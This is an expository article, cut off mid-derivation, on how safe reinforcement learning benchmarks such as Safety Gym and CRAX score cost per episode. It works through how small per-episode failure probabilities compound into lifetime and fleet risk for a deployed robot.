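# Short safe-reinforcement-learning benchmark episodes and failure risk over long deployments

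## What safe reinforcement learning benchmarks measure and what deployment requires

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. In each step, the agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number, called the reward, which is higher when the action serves the task better. Over many steps, the training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase the total reward. In control tasks, the agent operates a simulated or physical body, such as a wheeled robot that must reach a spot on the floor or a two-legged robot that must walk.

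Safe reinforcement learning requires an agent to avoid harm as well as earn reward. Researchers mostly test their methods in simulation, in runs of about a thousand steps, and score how much unsafe behaviour occurs. A working robot can complete a thousand steps in under a minute and then operate for years. It is far from clear that a score from the short runs supports any conclusion about those years, and finding out requires first establishing exactly what the score measures.

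### Episodes, costs and the constrained Markov decision process

A benchmark run is called an episode. It begins with a reset, which draws the environment's starting state from a fixed distribution, for example by placing the robot and obstacles at new random positions. It ends either at a time limit or in a termination, which happens when an event such as a walking robot falling over means the task can't sensibly continue.

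Unsafe behaviour has its own signal, the cost, which is often 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for any other. The alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward. In the OpenAI paper *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) proposed constraints as the standard approach because the designer has to guess the size of a penalty before training. The agent learns to be unsafe if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. With a separate cost, the designer sets a limit on it and the algorithm finds the trade-off between cost and reward.

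The usual mathematical form for this is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process is a model of sequential decisions in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. The constrained version adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected reward that a policy $\pi$ collects, $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected cost and $d$ for the limit. The problem is then

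$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

The formula leaves open how to add up costs over time. One can sum them over a finite run, sum them over an endless run with later costs weighted down (discounting), or take the average cost per step in the long run, and Ray and colleagues mention all of these. For their experiments they chose the finite sum:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d.$$

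Here $\tau$ is one episode produced by the policy, $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, $T$ is the step at which the episode ends, and $d$ is the episodic budget. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ means that the constraint applies to the average cost per episode. A policy that has no unsafe steps in nine episodes and 240 in the tenth has a mean cost of 24, so it meets a limit of 25, as does a policy that has 24 unsafe steps in every episode.

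### The Safety Gym protocol

Safety Gym, the benchmark released with the 2019 paper, is now "widely used but unmaintained", according to the *Safe Navigation* page in the documentation of its successor, Safety-Gymnasium. The details of its evaluation protocol still matter because researchers continue to use it.

Safety Gym has three simulated robots: Point, which slides on a plane, Car, which has two driven wheels, and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot can be given the task of reaching a goal area, pressing a highlighted button or pushing a box into place. It should stay out of certain circles on the ground and avoid fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Each pairing of robot and task has two levels of clutter, giving 18 environments with constraints.

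In all of these, the cost is 1 if the robot did something unsafe in that step and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues combined every source of danger into one such signal, so touching a vase counts the same as getting in the way of a gremlin. The layout changes at random at the start of every episode, a deliberate improvement on older benchmarks, where an agent could do well by memorising one course. The random layouts also mean that the evaluation averages over many fresh starts and never tests one robot in one building for long.

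In Ray and colleagues' experiments, every episode lasts 1,000 steps and the limit on expected cost is 25, two numbers that later work keeps repeating. Dividing the cost limit by the episode length gives 0.025, which the paper uses as the target for the cost rate, the total cost incurred during training divided by the total number of training steps. Ray and colleagues measured the cost rate alongside the final policy's reward and cost because they were studying safe exploration, which concerns the harm an agent does while it is still learning. They expected training to move from simulators to the real world, where an agent's early mistakes would hurt people.

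They argued that the cost rate should count every cost, including those within the budget, because equal sums of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk. They conceded that a much longer training run could "average away" bad behaviour near its start, and that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same rate as a steady one. Both limitations apply to any average cost, whether in training or in deployment.

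Safety Gym's environments supply a cost signal but set no limit on it. The paper leaves the form of the constraint and its threshold to the algorithm and the human designer. The threshold of 25, which later work reused, appears in the paper's experimental section as a hyperparameter, a setting the experimenter picks by hand, like network size or batch size. It was a reasonable target for comparing algorithms on cluttered courses, but it is not an estimate of how much harm a robot may do.

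### The same limit in later suites

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), developed at Peking University, rebuilt and extended Safety Gym. It kept the three original robots and added a racing car, a four-legged "ant", tasks with several agents, tasks with camera input, and 16 algorithms. The limit stayed at 25 for all of these algorithms. The usual episode length also stayed the same; according to Safety-Gymnasium's documentation, an episode of the Goal task ends when it passes 1,000 steps.

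Ji and colleagues define the cost in their constraint differently from the cost they report as the benchmark score. They define a policy's cost as a discounted sum over an infinite run, and they train with a discount factor of 0.99. With that factor, per-step costs of 0 or 1 can never add up to more than 100, however long the run. Yet their results table gives a cost of 943.57 for an unconstrained agent on the ant's speed-limit task, where each step over the limit costs 1. The reported figures must therefore be undiscounted episode totals, as in 2019, averaged over ten evaluation iterations with several random seeds (independent repeats of the training).

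CRAX, the most recent suite in this line, runs the simulation on graphics processors and is up to 200 times faster to train on than comparable benchmarks. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compare seven safe methods on eight tasks. They train each policy for 500 million steps, then run the final policy for 128 evaluation episodes. They call it safe if its total undiscounted cost per episode, averaged over those episodes, is below 25.

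CRAX keeps the same limit but changes the episode length. The table gives the settings for the eight tasks, with the robots that Tomilin and colleagues used in their main evaluation. Simulated time is the number of steps multiplied by each robot's control timestep, assuming the episode runs to its maximum length.

| CRAX task (robot) | Steps per episode | Simulated time | Limit of 25 spread over the steps |
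|---|---|---|---|
| Reach (two-link arm) | 200 | 4 s | 0.125 |
| Lift (six-legged Spider) | 500 | 25 s | 0.05 |
| Goal, Circle (Point) | 1,000 | 8 s | 0.025 |
| Height (Humanoid) | 1,000 | 15 s | 0.025 |
| Push (Point), Pathway (two-legged Walker) | 2,000 | 16 s | 0.0125 |
| Velocity (Humanoid) | 2,000 | 30 s | 0.0125 |

A policy can therefore incur ten times as much cost per step on the arm's task as on the longest tasks and still count as safe. This comparison is rough because several CRAX costs are no longer simple indicators of whether a step was unsafe. In Height, for instance, the cost grows with how far the robot's body rises above the permitted height, so a cost of 25 does not mean 25 unsafe steps.

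Some CRAX results show that the "safe" label has little to do with danger in the everyday sense. On the easiest level of Height and Pathway, the unconstrained algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which ignores costs, counts as safe, with mean costs of 20.2 and 15.0. Tomilin and colleagues note that the cost limit does not bind on those tasks. On the easiest level of Goal, PPO's cost is 100.4, and five of the constrained methods have costs between 24.8 and 25.2, so three of the five count as safe and the other two do not.

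This clustering occurs because cutting corners through hazards earns reward, so an algorithm that maximises reward under a cost limit tends to incur cost up to that limit. When Tomilin and colleagues changed the limit to 15 and to 35, one of the standard methods adjusted its behaviour to fit each new limit. On tasks like this, the episodic cost of a well-tuned agent mostly reflects the limit the experimenter chose, because an agent trained to a limit of 25 is not trained to reduce its cost to zero.

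CRAX also reports violations during training, but it adds up only the cost above the limit. An agent whose cost stays at 24 throughout therefore has a violation of zero, whereas the cost rate that Ray and colleagues recommended in 2019 would have counted all 24.

### What the benchmarks are for

The benchmarks' developers offered them for ranking algorithms, not for certifying a robot for its working life, so pointing out these limits is not a criticism of their work. Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym to measure research progress, and they describe its environments as inspired by practical safety problems in robotics, "though not exact simulations" of them. Ji and colleagues aim to evaluate and compare safety performance, and they warn that results may transfer poorly to complex real-world applications. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) say they built *GUARD*, another suite based on Safety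 Gym, because the variety of algorithms and tasks makes existing methods hard to compare.

The Safety Gym protocol works well for ranking algorithms because it gives them all the same episode length and cost limit, and a fresh random layout at every reset. Before 2019, papers used different environments and procedures, which made it hard to tell which method was better. Constrained policy optimisation, which Achiam and other colleagues published in 2017, solves for an update that respects the constraint at every stage of training. In its original paper it had looked stronger than the older Lagrangian methods, which raise a penalty on cost while the agent is over the limit and lower it when the agent is under. On the 18 Safety Gym environments, the order reversed. With the unconstrained PPO agent's violation of the limit set to 1, constrained policy optimisation had a violation of 0.593, and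 the two Lagrangian methods had 0.026 and 0.018.

The statistics are also designed for comparing algorithms. Tomilin and colleagues examined how many training runs a meaningful comparison needs. With two seeds, the 95% confidence interval on a final score extends about 90% of the mean to either side, and with five it extends 22%. These intervals describe uncertainty about an algorithm's average performance across training runs. Someone deploying a particular robot needs to know how often its trained policy will do something rare and harmful, and extra seeds do little to establish that.

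### Tasks that do not end

A deployed robot usually faces a continuing task, in which interaction has no natural end and all later outcomes count. The Goal task is also continuing, and only a time limit divides it into episodes. When the robot reaches its goal, a new one appears elsewhere while the rest of the layout stays the same. Tomilin and colleagues describe their version as a continuous task "with no terminal success state".

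In the benchmark, a time limit stops a task that would otherwise go on, and the simulator rearranges the world and resets the cost count to zero. Deployment has no such time limit or reset. If the robot wedges itself into a corner at step 999, it is still there at step 1,001, along with any wear or drift it has picked up. The robot's owner and the people who work next to it care about everything it does until it is scrapped, and for serious harm they care whether it happens at all. The mean cost per episode does not directly show how likely serious harm is over the robot's lifetime, since small chances of harm compound over a great many episodes.

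Safe reinforcement learning benchmarks measure the average cost a policy incurs in short episodes that each begin from a fresh start. Deployment requires knowing how likely the machine is to cause harm at some point in a very long run without resets. Benchmark results can be evidence about that likelihood, but estimating it from them requires further assumptions about what a unit of cost represents, whether step ten million resembles step ten, and harms too rare to have appeared in the test.

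### The example robot

A wheeled robot that carries goods around a building where people also work can illustrate these quantities. Its job is much like the Goal task. The example assumes that the robot takes 20 steps a second and works 8 hours a day, 365 days a year. These figures are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and don't describe any particular product.

This robot takes 50 seconds to complete a 1,000-step episode. In an 8-hour day it takes 576,000 steps, as many as in 576 benchmark episodes. If it works every day, it takes about 210 million steps a year, as many as in 210,240 episodes, and reaches its billionth step late in its fifth year.

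The rate of 20 steps a second is fairly modest. It matches the control timestep of the Ant and Spider robots in CRAX, but the Point robot there acts 125 times a second, and at that rate the same working day would hold 3,600 episodes instead of 576. The step rate is the first number to replace when redoing the calculation for a real machine, because every step count scales with it.

At the example robot's pace, 128 evaluation episodes of 1,000 steps amount to about an hour and 47 minutes of work, while 500 million training steps would take about 2.4 years. But the algorithm keeps changing the policy during training, so that experience is spread across many policies, and only the last one is deployed.

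## Turning a benchmark score into a rate of harmful events

To calculate lifetime risk from a benchmark's mean cost, an evaluator must first convert that cost into a rate of harmful events, such as incidents per hour of work. The conversion requires the record of each episode and a few decisions that the benchmark leaves to the evaluator.

### Failures, incidents and exposure

The evaluator first has to decide what counts as a failure. A designer might give the goods-carrying robot a cost of 1 for scraping a shelf, entering a marked-off area or hitting a person, though only the last is likely to injure anyone. Safety Gym, developed by Ray and colleagues, combines its dangers into one headline cost but also returns a separate cost for each kind of unsafe object at every step. An evaluator can use these to count collisions with moving objects separately from drives through a hazard circle.

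*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) reports that the cost of a step in Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks is the sum of several yes-or-no violation signals. As in some CRAX tasks, the headline cost may therefore not be a count of unsafe steps, because one step can add more than 1.

Unsafe steps also have to be grouped into incidents, since one harmful event can span many steps. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) compare two paths an agent could take that have similar total costs but whose longest unbroken runs of unsafe steps are 8 and 3. They consider a long violation more harmful than a few occasional ones. Their proposed metric takes the longest unsafe run as a fraction of the path's length, keeps the worst value in each batch of paths, and averages over batches. It measures how long the worst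 incidents last but not how many there are. Duration also doesn't always track harm, since a collision at full speed may take up a single step.

The simplest way to count incidents is to treat each unbroken run of unsafe steps as one. A robot skimming the edge of a forbidden zone may cross it several times in a second, so the rule also needs a minimum gap between incidents. At 20 steps a second, an evaluator might merge unsafe steps less than 20 steps apart. Choosing the gap before the test and publishing it matters more than its exact length.

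That leaves the unit of exposure. If $N$ is the number of incidents in $n$ episodes, $T_i$ the number of steps in episode $i$, and $f$ the number of steps per second, then

$$\text{per step} = \frac{N}{\sum_i T_i}, \qquad \text{per episode} = \frac{N}{n}, \qquad \text{per hour} = 3600\,f \times \frac{N}{\sum_i T_i}.$$

The sum uses the steps the robot actually took, because an episode that ends early provides less exposure than a full one. Deployment has no episodes, so hours are usually the most useful unit there. The example robot takes 72,000 steps an hour, as many as in 72 full benchmark episodes.

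### Three policies with a mean cost of 25

If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, three different policies for this robot can all have a mean cost of 25 per episode. The first makes 25 contacts in every episode, each lasting one step and well apart from the others. The second intrudes once per episode, for 25 steps in a row. The third has no unsafe steps in 39 episodes out of 40 and is unsafe for all 1,000 steps of the other.

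| | 25 brief contacts in every episode | One 25-step intrusion in every episode | 1,000 unsafe steps in one episode out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents per step | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.000025 |
| Incidents per episode | 25 | 1 | 0.025 |
| Incidents per hour | 1,800 | 72 | 1.8 |
| Length of each incident | 0.05 s | 1.25 s | 50 s |
| Violation-free episodes | 0% | 0% | 97.5% |

All three have the same mean cost and so spend 90 seconds of every hour in violation, but their incident rates can differ by a factor of 1,000. Ray and colleagues' view that equal sums of cost usually carry equal risk would be right if the chance of harm grew in proportion to the time spent in violation. But if each entry into the unsafe state carries the same chance of harm, however short the stay, the brief contacts cause harm a thousand times as often as the rare long failures.

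Costs in real evaluations can vary widely between episodes. Tetteh and Fleming ran trained policies from five standard algorithms for 100 episodes each on Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks and recorded the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. This average was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit of 25. Most of the policies also exceeded the limit on mean cost, so the usual score was enough to show a problem. On the easier Goal task, though, constrained policy optimisation had a mean cost of 19, which is within the limit, while its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139. Those episodes contributed 13.9 of the 19, or almost three quarters of the total cost.

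### What an expected cost can bound

An expected cost does put some limits on how often violations occur. Let $C$ be the total cost of an episode. By Markov's inequality, which holds for any quantity that can't be negative,

$$P(C \ge a) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{a} \quad \text{for any } a > 0.$$

The reason is that episodes costing at least $a$ contribute at least $a \times P(C \ge a)$ to the mean, and the other episodes can't bring it down by contributing a negative amount. When costs are whole numbers, an episode with any violation costs at least 1. Setting $a = 1$ gives

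$$P(\text{any violation}) = P(C \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[C].$$

With the benchmark's limit of 25, the inequality only shows that the probability of a violation is at most 25, which is true of every policy. A limit of 0.01, which is 2,500 times stricter, would guarantee at most one violating episode in a hundred.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) derives the same bound differently. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the sum of the probabilities of being in one at each step, which equals the expected number of unsafe steps. This form of the bound fails for fractional costs like the one in CRAX's Height task, where an episode could contain a violation and still have a cost of only 0.2. An evaluator would first have to convert such costs to 0 or 1.

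The mean cost also sets a minimum share of episodes with violations. A 1,000-step episode with step costs of 0 or 1 has a total cost of at most 1,000, so a mean of exactly 25 requires violations in at least one episode out of 40. That share is therefore between 2.5% and 100%. If the example robot's work resembled the benchmark and its mean cost really were 25, at least 14 of its 576 episodes on an average day would contain a violation.

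In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) build the violation probability into training. They want a robot to stay safe for a whole episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. For an episode of $H$ steps, they assign a cost of $1-\delta/H$ to each unsafe step and $-\delta/H$ to each safe one, and require the expected total to be at most zero. Without discounting, this limits the expected number of unsafe steps to $\delta$, so by the bound above, the probability of any violation during the episode is also at most $\delta$. They used a smoothed version of this cost because constraining the probability directly tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal was so sparse. When training a humanoid robot and a small drone, they reported the fraction of episodes with at least one violation, which is much closer to what a deployer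 needs than a mean cost.

Mestres and colleagues point out that constraints on expected cost and on violation probability are not equivalent. A small expected cost implies a small violation probability, but the reverse is not true, as the policy with rare long failures shows. One way to make them agree is to count a violation only once. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) does this by treating the unsafe event as a state that the agent can enter at most once per episode, so the expected cost equals the probability of a violation. With recorded episodes, an evaluator can count only the first unsafe step in each episode to get the share of episodes with a violation, or count each incident once to get the mean number of incidents per episode.

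### Setting the limit to zero

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a positive cost limit is the wrong specification for serious harm. They accept it for wear or resource use, where some cost is tolerable if it stays low on average. For catastrophic failure they see no meaningful "acceptable" amount, and they object that a positive threshold mixes up the statement of the problem with a setting of the algorithm. Their own problem is

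$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\exists t:\ c(s_t) > 0\right] = 0,$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, so that the policy must never incur a cost. In practice they require the expected total cost to be zero. Since costs can't be negative, no violation on one run can cancel against good behaviour on another.

A policy that meets this requirement may not exist. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) define potentially unsafe states by working backwards from the unsafe ones. A state is potentially unsafe if every available action has some chance of leading to an unsafe or potentially unsafe state. No policy can guarantee zero cost for a robot that starts in such a state.

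Even where zero-cost policies exist, current methods have trouble finding one that also performs the task. Constrained policy optimisation looks for a better policy within a trust region, a small neighbourhood of the current policy. If no policy there meets the cost limit, it takes a recovery step that lowers the cost and ignores the reward. With a limit of zero, it can spend much of its training on recovery steps and produce a robot that stays safe by achieving very little. SB-TRPO (safety-biased trust region policy optimisation) requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region, 75% in the main experiments, and uses the remaining freedom to improve reward. Wagner and colleagues prove that, when the numbers of states and actions are finite, an idealised version converges to the lowest achievable cost and the best reward at that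 cost. The practical algorithm approximates this version with estimated gradients, and they prove only local improvements for it.

The SB-TRPO paper compares its method with ten others on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using the most cluttered level for navigation. Every baseline had a cost limit of 0. Each method trained for 20 million steps with five seeds, and the reported figures are averages over the last 50 episodes. Besides reward and cost, the paper reports the safety probability (the share of episodes with zero cost) and the safe reward (the mean reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero).

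The table gives some of their results for the Point robot on the Goal task. TRPO-Lagrangian is one of the Lagrangian methods, PCPO is a projection-based method related to constrained policy optimisation, and FOCOPS solves almost the same problem with simpler updates.

| Method | Mean cost | Violation-free episodes | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 18 | 68% | 1.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 17 | 79% | 0.09 |
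| PCPO | 18 | 81% | −1.3 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 9.3 | 86% | −1.3 |
| FOCOPS | 88 | 34% | 2.2 |

SB-TRPO has the best safe reward among methods that were violation-free in at least half of their episodes. The safer methods in the table have rewards near or below zero, and a negative reward on this task means the robot tends to move away from its goals. SB-TRPO did much better on easier tasks, with 99% of episodes violation-free for a car circling inside a boundary and 100%, after rounding, for a one-legged hopper with a speed limit. Fifty episodes per seed are too few to show that the hopper's violation rate is very low.

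SB-TRPO's mean cost of 18 in the table would pass the usual limit of 25, yet 32% of its episodes contain a violation, which would give the example robot about 184 violating episodes a day. PCPO has the same mean cost but violations in only 19% of episodes, so its violating episodes must be considerably worse on average, with a cost of about 95 each compared with 56 for SB-TRPO.

No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, even with a limit of zero. Wagner and colleagues attribute this partly to sparse cost signals and noisy gradient estimates, and they recommend adding safeguards at deployment. A zero limit specifies the designer's goal, but the trained policy's violation rate still has to be measured. Relaxing the limit to 15 made the baselines less safe on the easier tasks without substantially increasing their reward. On the harder tasks, it increased their reward modestly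 but made them clearly less safe.

### When a positive limit makes sense

Positive cost limits are reasonable when the cost isn't itself a serious harm. Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, below which reducing the cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends soft limits for exploration in simulation, for constraints that express preferences, and for violations from which the system can recover, such as going slightly too fast. It reserves hard limits for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, and notes that methods for enforcing them need accurate models and often produce cautious behaviour. Wachi and colleagues observe that stricter constraints usually reduce reward, so the choice should depend on how much safety the application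 needs.

Energy use is perhaps the clearest example of a legitimate budget. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an electric car whose total consumption must stay below the charge in its battery until it reaches a charging station. Driving uses energy, so the limit can't be zero. But it has to hold on every trip, because a limit on average consumption would let the car run out of charge on some trips.

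In other cases the cost is a proxy for harm. Driving through a hazard circle in Safety Gym, for instance, damages nothing. For the example robot, the designer might assign a cost whenever it comes within half a metre of a person, knowing that most such approaches end without contact. A positive cost limit is reasonable here, but the evaluator also needs to know the chance that an approach ends in contact.

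Suppose, for illustration, that one approach in 10,000 ends in contact with a person, regardless of its length. The policy with one approach per episode would hit someone about every 139 working hours, or 17 days. The policy with 25 brief approaches per episode would hit someone within the first working day on average, and the policy with rare, long failures would take almost two years. All three would have the same benchmark score. The fraction of approaches that end in contact is hard to measure in a simulator that doesn't model how people react to a robot, and it probably also depends on speed and duration.

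### What an evaluation report should record

An evaluation can supply most of what these calculations need with little extra work, since the simulator already produces the cost at every step. Along with the mean cost, it should report the share of episodes without violations, the number of incidents of each type, and the rule for separating one incident from the next.

Severity needs to be reported separately from frequency, because neither can be inferred from the other. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) ask both how often each method exceeds its budget and by how much. Tetteh and Fleming's average over the worst tenth of episodes and the length of the longest incident both help measure severity. For physical harm, the speed or force of a contact is more informative than either.

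The report should also give the step at which each episode's first violation occurs, and record episodes without one as having no violation by the final step. Violations that cluster just after the reset may come from starting positions next to a hazard, which a robot that never resets would be in less often. If first violations become more frequent towards the end among episodes that had none until then, the rate in continuous operation may be higher than the episode average.

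Finally, every count should be reported with the total steps and hours over which it was collected, all from one fixed policy. Suppose the policy that is unsafe throughout one episode in 40 is run for 128 episodes, as in CRAX. It would pass with three bad episodes, a measured mean cost of 23.4, but fail with four, a mean cost of 31.3. It also has about a 4% chance of having no bad episodes and scoring zero.

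## Compounding the rate over the deployment lifetime

Suppose the example robot has a known probability $p$ of 0.001 of one kind of failure, such as hitting a person, in a 1,000-step episode. (Measuring so small a $p$ is a separate problem.) This policy would look very good on a benchmark because it would have an 88% chance of completing 128 evaluation episodes without a failure.

### Risk over a day, a year and a fleet

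The robot gets through $N$ episodes without a failure only if it gets through each one. If the failure probability is $p$ in every episode, whatever happened before, the survival probability is $(1-p)^N$. The lifetime risk $R$, the probability of at least one failure, is then

$$R = 1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-Np}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. The robot's working day is as long as 576 episodes, and both versions of the formula give a 44% chance of at least one failure in that day. If the robot goes back to work after each failure, it will average about 210 failing episodes a year. The chance of a year without a failure is below $10^{-91}$.

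Solving the formula for $p$ gives the failure rate that a risk target requires:

$$p = 1-(1-R)^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln(1-R)}{N}.$$

For a yearly failure risk of 1% over 210,240 episodes, $p$ has to be about $4.8\times10^{-8}$. That is one failure in 21 million episodes, or roughly one per century of this robot's work, and about 21,000 times lower than the rate that looked very good on the benchmark.

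A fleet of $M$ identical robots runs $MN$ episodes instead of $N$. If each of a thousand robots has a 1% yearly risk, the fleet will have about ten failures a year, and at least one is almost certain. Keeping the whole fleet's yearly risk at 1% requires reducing $p$ by another factor of about a thousand.

| Failure probability per episode | One robot, one day | One robot, one year | 1,000 robots, one year | Expected failures, 1,000 robots, one year |
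|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 44% | ≈100% | ≈100% | 210,240 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.57% | 88% | ≈100% | 2,102 |
| $4.8\times10^{-8}$ | 0.0028% | 1% | >99.99% | 10 |
| $4.8\times10^{-11}$ | 0.0000028% | 0.001% | 1% | 0.01 |

### What holds without independence

Multiplying survival probabilities assumes that failing in one episode makes failure in another neither more nor less likely. Two weaker results don't need this assumption. The expected number of failing episodes is the sum of the episodes' failure probabilities, because expectations add up whether or not the events are related. And, as with the unsafe steps within one episode, the probability of at least one failure can't exceed that sum. With $p_i$ for the failure probability in episode $i$,

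$$P(\text{at least one failure}) \le \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i,$$

which equals $Np$ if every episode has the same probability. Mathematicians call this the union bound, or Boole's inequality. It loses very little when $Np$ is small: at $p = 4.8\times10^{-8}$ it limits the yearly risk to 1.01%. Once $Np$ is above 1, it has no content.

Dependence between episodes can make the true risk higher or lower than the independent formula gives. Suppose a software fault occurs exactly once every 1,000 episodes, and a robot's starting point in that cycle is unknown. Each episode still has a failure probability of 0.001, but the daily risk is $Np$, or 57.6%. A failure within 1,000 episodes is certain, whereas the independent formula gives a probability of 63%.

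Clustered failures have the opposite effect. The policy in the previous section that is unsafe throughout one episode in 40 is in violation for 2.5% of its steps. An evaluator who treats the steps as independent and compounds that 2.5% over a 1,000-step episode would calculate a practically 100% chance of a violation per episode, but the actual chance is 2.5%.

*Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Janson, Schmerling and Pavone, 2015) found errors of this kind in methods that robot planners were using. In its simulations, a robot follows a planned path past obstacles while noise pushes it off course. In one test, with about a hundred points along the path, adding up the collision probabilities at each point gave a risk of 22.67%, and the formula that assumes independence gave 20.35%. Simulating whole paths gave 1.01%. Both shortcuts get worse with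 more points, because they count the same near miss at several neighbouring points. As the number of points grows, the sum tends to infinity and the independence formula tends to 1, whatever the true risk. The sum never understates the risk of a collision at the chosen points, but Janson and colleagues note that the independence formula has no such guarantee.

*On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) describes the same problem and proposes counting only collisions in the area the robot has newly swept at each point. This resembles counting incidents instead of unsafe steps. For the example robot, it is safer to compound the rate over episodes or hours than over steps a twentieth of a second apart.

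The union bound can also be used to design a controller. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) build a shield, a monitor that replaces the agent's action with a backup policy's when the agent's is too risky. Each step $t$ has a risk budget $\epsilon_t$. The shield allows the agent's action only if the chance of ever failing is below that budget when the backup policy takes over from the next step on. They prove that if the budgets add up to at most $\epsilon$, and the backup policy meets the same limit from every starting state, the whole run fails with probability at most $\epsilon$.

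For an episode of $T$ steps, each step can have a budget of $\epsilon/T$, or $10^{-5}$ when $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 1{,}000$. If the example robot kept this budget and never reset, its per-step budgets would sum to 1 after 100,000 steps, or 83 minutes. For an endless run, the budgets must sum to at most $\epsilon$, and Goodall and Belardinelli suggest $\epsilon_t = 6\epsilon/(\pi^2(t+1)^2)$. This schedule assigns 61% of the total to the first step and leaves less than $2\times10^{-14}$ per step by the end of the first working day. The agent would then rarely be allowed to act unless the backup policy could keep the robot safe almost indefinitely, which is possible only in some systems.

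A guarantee for one episode still has to be compounded like any other $p$. This applies both to the $\delta$ that Mestres and colleagues set as the permitted chance of leaving the safe set during an episode and to the safety probabilities of 0.95 to 0.99 that Goodall and Belardinelli require when comparing their shield with a rival one. At a safety probability of 0.99 per episode, the example robot would have a 99.7% chance of failing in its first day.

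Guarantees on average cost don't weaken with time, but they limit the rate of unsafe steps rather than the chance that one ever occurs. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) shows that if a safe action is always available and the expected cost of each step is at most $\delta$, then the long-run average cost is also at most $\delta$. The proof relies only on adding expectations, so it doesn't require the steps to be independent. But a $\delta$ of 0.001 would allow the example robot an average of 72 unsafe steps an hour indefinitely.

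### Rates that differ between robots

The simple formula also assumes that $p$ never changes. A more general one replaces it with the hazard rate $h_i$, the probability of a first failure in episode $i$ given none so far:

$$R = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-h_i).$$

This is exact for any kind of dependence, because each factor is conditional on having survived the earlier episodes. The simple formula is the special case where the hazard rate equals $p$ in every episode.

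One reason the hazard can change is that some robots fail more often than others. Suppose half of the robots never fail and the other half fail with probability 0.002 per episode. The average is still 0.001, but the chance that a randomly chosen robot fails at least once is 34% over a day instead of 44%, and it stays near 50% over a year instead of approaching 100%. The expected number of failing episodes is still 210 per robot per year on average, but they all occur in the half that can fail, at about 420 per robot.

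The hazard falls over time because the bad robots tend to fail sooner, which leaves a higher share of good ones among the survivors. A robot that has run for a day without failing has a 76% chance of being a good one, so its failure probability in the next episode is about 0.0005. More generally, robots with different constant failure rates survive more often, on average, than robots that all have the average rate. Compounding the average rate therefore overstates the risk for a single robot picked from such a group.

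A fleet's chance of failure depends on whether the robots share the flaw. For ten robots from the half-and-half example, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 99.9% if each robot is independently good or bad, perhaps because some have a faulty sensor. If they all run the same policy and the uncertainty is about that policy, the chance is 50%, but if the policy is bad, all ten fail repeatedly. The expected number of failing episodes is about 2,100 in both cases. Since developers copy a trained policy onto every unit, shared flaws seem at least as likely as separate ones.

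Buildings can differ in the same way, but the benchmark results don't show it because the layout changes at every reset. A failure rate of 0.001 per episode could mean that the robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in every layout, or that it always fails in one layout out of a thousand. The record of failed and successful episodes looks the same in both cases. A deployed robot, however, stays in one building. In the first case, it will almost certainly fail within weeks. In the second, it has a 99.9% chance of never failing and a 0.1% chance of working in a building where it fails 576 times a day.

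### Risk that builds up after a reset

The hazard can also rise while a robot runs. Suppose the example robot starts in a safe condition, where it can't fail, and moves into a risky one with probability 0.0001 per step, perhaps because its position estimate becomes less accurate. In the risky condition, it fails with probability 0.0005 per step and can't return to the safe condition.

Let $S_t$ be the probability of surviving $t$ steps from each starting condition. To survive $t+1$ steps, the robot has to survive the first one and then $t$ more from wherever that step leaves it, so

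$$\begin{pmatrix} S_{t+1}(\text{safe}) \\ S_{t+1}(\text{risky}) \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9999 & 0.0001 \\ 0 & 0.9995 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} S_t(\text{safe}) \\ S_t(\text{risky}) \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both probabilities are 1 at $t=0$. Applying the matrix $t$ times gives, for a robot that starts in the safe condition,

$$S_t(\text{safe}) = 1.25\times0.9999^t - 0.25\times0.9995^t.$$

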